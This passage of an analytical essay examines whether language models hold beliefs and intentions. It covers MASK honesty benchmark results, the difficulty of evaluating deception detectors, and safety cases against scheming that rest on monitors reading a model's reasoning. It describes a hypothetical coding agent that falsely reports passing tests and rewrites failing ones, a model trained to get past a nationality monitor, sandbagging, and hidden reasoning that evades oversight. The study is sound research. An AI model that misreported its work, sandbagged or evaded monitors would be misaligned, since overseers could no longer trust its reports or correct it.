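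The method's success with facts makes the result on strategies harder to interpret, because it finds and changes "repeat", a strategy, in the same way as "spider", a conclusion about the world. The "repeat" state could be an intention to choose A again, or a judgement that repeating is the right response to the happy outcome, which the model then acts on. To distinguish these, the researchers could tell Claude that someone else will make the next choice. The judgement should remain, but Claude would have no reason to keep the intention.

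Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had a similar problem with belief. To measure how strongly a model represented an answer such as "Paris", they used Patchscopes to turn its activations into text and checked whether the text mentioned Paris. Strengthening the representation of the answer the model had not chosen shifted the two answers' relative scores in the expected direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance. These figures include shifts that left the final answer unchanged, though the researchers report that some answers did change. Random noise and unrelated representations had no similar effect.

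They call these representations beliefs because they guide the model's answer, whether or not the model treats them as true. By that definition, an intention to say "New York" would also count as a belief. Their results suggest that the measure picks up such intentions. With the same false statement in the prompt, Gemma's typical score was −0.01 when the instructions said to trust its own knowledge and −0.49 when they said to treat the user as authoritative. Instructing the model to defer to the user affects what it should say but gives it no new evidence about where the capital of France is.

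### Intention, instruction-following and prediction

In the banana game and on the grids, the model's goal came from its prompt. The model could still have had intentions, but these tests limit what we can conclude, because a model that adopts any goal it receives may have none of its own. The heart attack conversation is better evidence that the model had its own goal, since the prompt didn't tell GPT-4 to get the user to a doctor. But that conversation is also the easiest of the three to explain as the model repeating advice it had learned.

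Prediction is harder to separate from intention because, when a model writes its own text, predicting the next word and deciding to write it can have the same effect. The two lead to different behaviour when something goes wrong. If GPT-4 only expected the user to say "banana", it should expect this less after the user says they hate fruit, but if it intended to make the user say "banana", it should try another approach. Its new hints after the user mentioned an apple are a small example of trying another approach, and rebuilding a fallen tower is a clearer one.

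The behavioural evidence therefore supports the claim that language models can act to bring about an outcome, use means to achieve it and stop using those means when they are no longer needed, at least when a prompt sets the goal. The evidence that they stay committed to a goal is much weaker. Of the experiments on internal states, the repeat-or-switch experiment comes closest to identifying an intention, while the experiment on disowned words mainly concerns self-report.

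None of these studies guaranteed or blocked an outcome while tracking the internal state thought to represent the aim. Researchers could try this in the grids by removing the door to see whether the key disappears from the decoded plan, then blocking a corridor to see whether the plan changes while the goal stays the same. If changing only the internal state for the goal then made the model go somewhere else, they would have evidence from both behaviour and activations about the same intention.

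## Use of the tests in judging deception and scheming

Suppose a coding agent runs 40 tests on a program, two fail, and the agent reports that all 40 passed. To call this a lie, we need to know what the agent believed. To call it deception, we also need to know what it intended, and to call it part of a scheme, we need to know what it was planning.

In the weakest sense, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, add that the speaker must intend the listener to accept it as true. An actor playing Hamlet says many things that are lies in the first sense but not in the second. Smith and colleagues use "strategic deception" for a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something. An agent can do this without lying, for instance by reporting that 38 tests passed and leaving out the two that did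 not.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. The system's goals must differ from those its developers intended, it must hide them, and it must carry out plans with several steps. The coding agent would be scheming if it wanted access to the company's servers, misreported the tests to win the user's trust, and rewrote the failing tests so that nobody would find out.

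### Four explanations of one false statement

Suppose the agent's prompt told it to play a boastful programmer, supplied a report template ending in "all tests passed", and said the user would accept the work only if the tests passed. The agent may have said that all the tests passed because it misread the results, was playing its role, was following the template, or was trying to get its work accepted. A tester can rerun the conversation with one change at a time. The table shows whether the agent would still say that all the tests passed after each change.

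| Explanation | Neutral question about the same results | Role removed | Template removed | Work accepted whatever the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Role-play | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction-following | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deception | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The neutral question tests belief, and the last column is Ward and colleagues' test of intention, which guarantees the outcome the agent supposedly wants.

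Real results would be harder to interpret. If the template and the wish for acceptance were each enough to produce the false report, the tester would have to remove both together. A role might change what the agent believes about the results, which would look the same as role-play. The most serious problem is that a deceptive agent that suspected a check would say "all passed" every time, just like an agent that had made an error. Evidence from activations would be most valuable here, if the probes were reliable enough.

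These reruns would not reveal a scheme, because they cover only one reply. The tester could look for one by restoring the tests the agent rewrote and checking whether the agent finds another way to hide the failures.

### The MASK benchmark

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, compares what models say under pressure with what they say when asked neutrally. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each one concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Ren and colleagues test a model on each fact in four steps:

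1. They give the model a *pressure prompt*, which is a realistic task, such as drafting a press statement, that gives it a reason to misstate the fact.
2. They ask about the fact neutrally three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two indirect questions.
3. A second language model works out what each answer implies about the fact, or records that the answer is unclear.
4. A program compares the results. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has no belief about the fact. If the model avoided the issue under pressure, it was evasive. If it contradicted its consistent neutral answer, it lied.

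This procedure separates honesty from accuracy. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

Of the ten models in the main comparison, Grok 2 lied most often (63.0% of examples) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (26.6%). No model told the truth outright in more than 46% of examples. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that refused every pressured request would score 100%.

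Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been true. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or clearly lies. However, they wrote the intention to mislead into the scenarios rather than testing for it, so MASK measures contradiction between two answers and assumes the rest of the definition.

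Newer models do much better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 88.3%, counting only cases where the model's belief was identifiable, and Code World Model itself about 45%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, lists 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 70B's activations raised its score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

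A high MASK score doesn't show that a model would be bad at deceiving people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as a secret impostor, and found no statistically significant relationship. With only 12 models, the comparison could easily have missed one.

### Whether the neutral answer is the belief

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. This definition is reasonable, but it assumes that the model has the same belief when a prompt does pressure it to lie. They tried to ensure this by leaving out prompts that offered new evidence.

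Smith and colleagues found a prompt that did seem to change a model's belief. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini stopped claiming to be Qwen as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. A MASK-style comparison would count "I am Qwen" as a lie in both cases, although Gemini may have accepted the claim in the first.

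The MASK scenarios raise the opposite problem, because models may not believe them. In one, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it snapped to attention, its "posture ramrod straight", and then assured the president that all was well. It seems to have been writing a story, but MASK would label its reply a lie. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. It rarely gave those answers for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made Gemini suspicious, so its guesses are only weak evidence of what it assumed while replying to the scenarios.

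The secret agent scenario belongs to a group in which the prompt supplies the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that this group has no neutral questions, so the method assumes that the model believes its prompt. Instruction-following could also explain some results. Scale Labs reports that 15% to 25% of the prompts in most groups are direct, as are about half of those that request disinformation.

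MASK can also miss deception. In one scenario, a church's staff know that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks about them. The model admitted that the staff knew of a "minor pest issue", but invented claims that it was nowhere near the sanctuary and that a pest control company was dealing with it. MASK counted the reply as honest because it checked only whether the staff knew about the rodents.

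Smith and colleagues think these errors matter less for comparing models with MASK than for labeling individual replies. That would be right if the errors affected all models equally. But they also found that larger, newer models generally considered the scenarios less plausible, so some of the differences in scores may reflect how plausible each model found the scenarios.

### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

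To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough of these. Role-play and changes of belief make many examples ambiguous, and a model that clearly misleads someone may not be doing so strategically.

They illustrate this with animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, and would stop if the opponent could see the cards. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play could be acting on instinct like the opossum or bluffing like the poker player. To find out, we could check whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

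Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training task was so narrow.

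They consider several ways around the labelling problem, including looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce, and detecting them would catch most of the deception that matters. But this still requires evidence of what the model believes, and it is unclear whether fiction should count. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) suggests that models handle several kinds of falsehood alike. Llama 3.1 8B lied 60.9% of the time when ordered to. Weight edits based on examples of ordered lies cut this by 26.7 percentage points, while edits based on fiction cut it by 51.9 points and edits based on mistakes by 39.6. Edits based on truthful paraphrases had almost no effect. If these kinds of falsehood share a mechanism, a detector that relies on it might well respond to fiction too.

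Researchers can also label a reply as deceptive when the model's chain of thought states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models. But a detector tested only on such examples might just be recognising talk of deception, and researchers would mislabel deceptive replies as honest when the chain of thought didn't state the intention.

Training a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it seems more controlled, but testers still have to check that the model holds the belief, as the experiments on implanted beliefs showed. Checking is harder if the training also teaches the model not to admit the belief. One solution is to choose beliefs that affect other behaviour. A model trained to think that its user is a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender, may still tailor its advice to a woman.

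Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about judging agents in realistic settings. The coding agent's report, for example, is more suspicious if the agent also deleted the log of the failed tests. However, there are also more possible innocent explanations in realistic settings, such as routine clean-up of old files.

A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody could confirm it without examples of strategic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, because existing datasets contain quite different behaviours, from false statements to strategic omissions.

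The most promising of their proposals tests the detector without needing labels for which statements are lies. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector must be providing useful information. But the detector might only have learned to recognise something specific to the game, such as which player is the werewolf, so researchers would also have to try it on other games.

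### Latent planning in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. Balesni and colleagues divide the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(scheming causes harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(causes harm | will scheme)

They don't expect anyone to calculate these probabilities reliably. The formula is useful because it shows that a developer only has to establish that one factor is very small. An *inability argument* for scheming concerns the first factor.

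To test this ability, Balesni and colleagues propose giving a model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme. The model would have to realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, and then play along for the time being, evade or disable the oversight, or try to change the overseer's goals. They distinguish *visible* reasoning of this kind, which a monitor could easily notice in the model's output, from *obfuscated* reasoning, which is disguised in the output, and *hidden* reasoning, which doesn't appear in any output the monitor can see.

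Hidden reasoning may take place in an unmonitored scratchpad or entirely in the model's activations. Latent planning matters because of the second possibility. The argument that a model's written reasoning would reveal a scheme goes roughly as follows:

1. To cause serious harm by scheming, the model would have to reason about how to get round its overseers.
2. It can't do this reasoning in its activations alone.
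3. It can't disguise the reasoning when it writes it down.
4. A monitor reads everything it writes and would recognise such reasoning.
5. Therefore the monitor would notice a scheme before it caused serious harm.

If the model couldn't scheme at all, the monitor would be unnecessary. This stronger claim requires evidence that the model can't reason through a scheme even when its reasoning is visible.

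In research on latent planning, Hanna and Ameisen reported a lack of long-range planning in the fairly small models they tested. This supports the second premise for those models but is little evidence about larger ones. A more direct test would be to put a model in conflict with an overseer, prevent it from writing any reasoning, and check whether it still chooses a sequence of actions that makes sense only as a way of evading oversight.

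A model that fails this test might have failed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Balesni and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's output for signs of sandbagging, but this works only if the model can't reason about sandbagging in its activations, which is what the test was supposed to establish. They also warn against arguing that a model is unable to sandbag when the test concerns an ability that sandbagging requires. Training the model on examples of the best possible performance could avoid this circularity, provided the model can't resist the training and the examples are the best it could do.

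Smith and colleagues agree that current models struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing down their reasoning. The most sophisticated examples they know of all involve written reasoning, though they acknowledge that this may partly be because deception is much harder to identify without it. Future models may do more computation before each token, write in code, or reason in activations instead of words, and any of these would weaken the argument.

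A developer could instead argue that the model is unlikely to scheme even if it can. The obvious test is to offer it fake opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots. But a scheming model might take only one good opportunity in 10,000. A thousand honeypots would then have less than a 10% chance of catching it, while a million real opportunities would lead to about 100 attempts. Balesni and colleagues therefore think that, for now, arguments about a model's goals can support a safety case but can't be its main basis.

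The third factor depends much less on the model's mental states. Developers can assume that the model is hostile and have a team of experts try to defeat the safeguards on its behalf. This shows whether the safeguards would hold, as long as the experts are better at attacking them than the model is.

### The criticism that researchers over-attribute mental states

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers collected such anecdotes but didn't work out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that his trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

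Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the work on scheming. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on GPT-4's behalf.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing controls. In a well-known study of sandbagging, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. Models that simply follow instructions would do the same. In other studies, a model has one goal from its instructions, learns of a conflicting one, and wavers between them. They suggest repeating such studies with harmless content, such as a choice between two desserts, where nobody would call the same wavering scheming.

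Finally, they think researchers use mental terms too freely. Models can often tell whether a transcript comes from a test, and one paper concluded that they "know when they are being evaluated". But a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. A model can also act ruthlessly in a fictional scenario without having ruthless goals, just as an actor can when playing a gangster.

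These criticisms are mostly right about the studies they discuss and are compatible with functional definitions. Summerfield and colleagues accept that mental terms can reasonably describe behaviour. They say that calling a model deceptive requires evidence that it represents the truth while stating something else. Ren and colleagues tried to provide something close to this evidence.

They also answer several objections, including that scheming would be so dangerous that even weak evidence should count. They reply that the stakes shouldn't affect how we assess the evidence. This seems correct, and accepting it needn't delay precautions, since a developer can guard against a 5% risk without claiming that the risk is 90%.

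Another objection is that a model can scheme while following instructions. For instance, a company might tell a chatbot to sell as many subscriptions as possible, and the chatbot might mislead customers to do so. Summerfield and colleagues answer that this is much less worrying than a model that forms harmful goals by itself, because people can change the instructions. That is a good reason to find out where a goal came from. But the chatbot would still be deceiving its customers, so showing that it followed an instruction doesn't always rule out deception.

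Smolin and Wilder partly answer the more general doubt about applying mental terms to models. They point out that evaluations of deception presuppose beliefs, and they found in experiments that a single degree of belief predicts many of a capable model's choices. This result makes it harder to dismiss talk of belief as mere anthropomorphism, but it doesn't show that models have lasting goals of their own, which is the more contentious part of the claim that they scheme.

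### Which decisions need a mental term

Many decisions about AI systems need only behavioural evidence. The user of the coding agent can run the tests with a separate program and reject the code if any fail, without asking why the report was wrong. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that developers can measure flattery and train it away whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone.

Rules for releasing models can also rely on behaviour. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a 50% limit on dishonesty and then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. xAI said it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. In the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI defines deception as knowingly making false statements that are meant to be believed, and measures it with a modified version of MASK. The limit would work equally well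 if xAI described the score as how often a model contradicts its neutral answers under pressure. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It didn't need to establish what the models had intended to make that change.

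Mental terms become necessary when a decision depends on how a model will behave in untested circumstances. A good safety record means little if the model behaved well only because it believed someone was watching. To rely on the record, a developer needs evidence about whether the model can tell tests from real use, and whether it has any goal that would lead it to act differently in real use. Past outputs alone can't supply this evidence, because an honest model and a scheming one could have produced the same outputs.

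The remedy often depends on mental states too. If the coding agent misread the test results, clearer test output might be enough. If it followed the template, the remedy is to change the template. But if it lied to get its work accepted, penalising the false reports that people catch could teach it to lie more carefully. The user would then also have good reason to check its other work.
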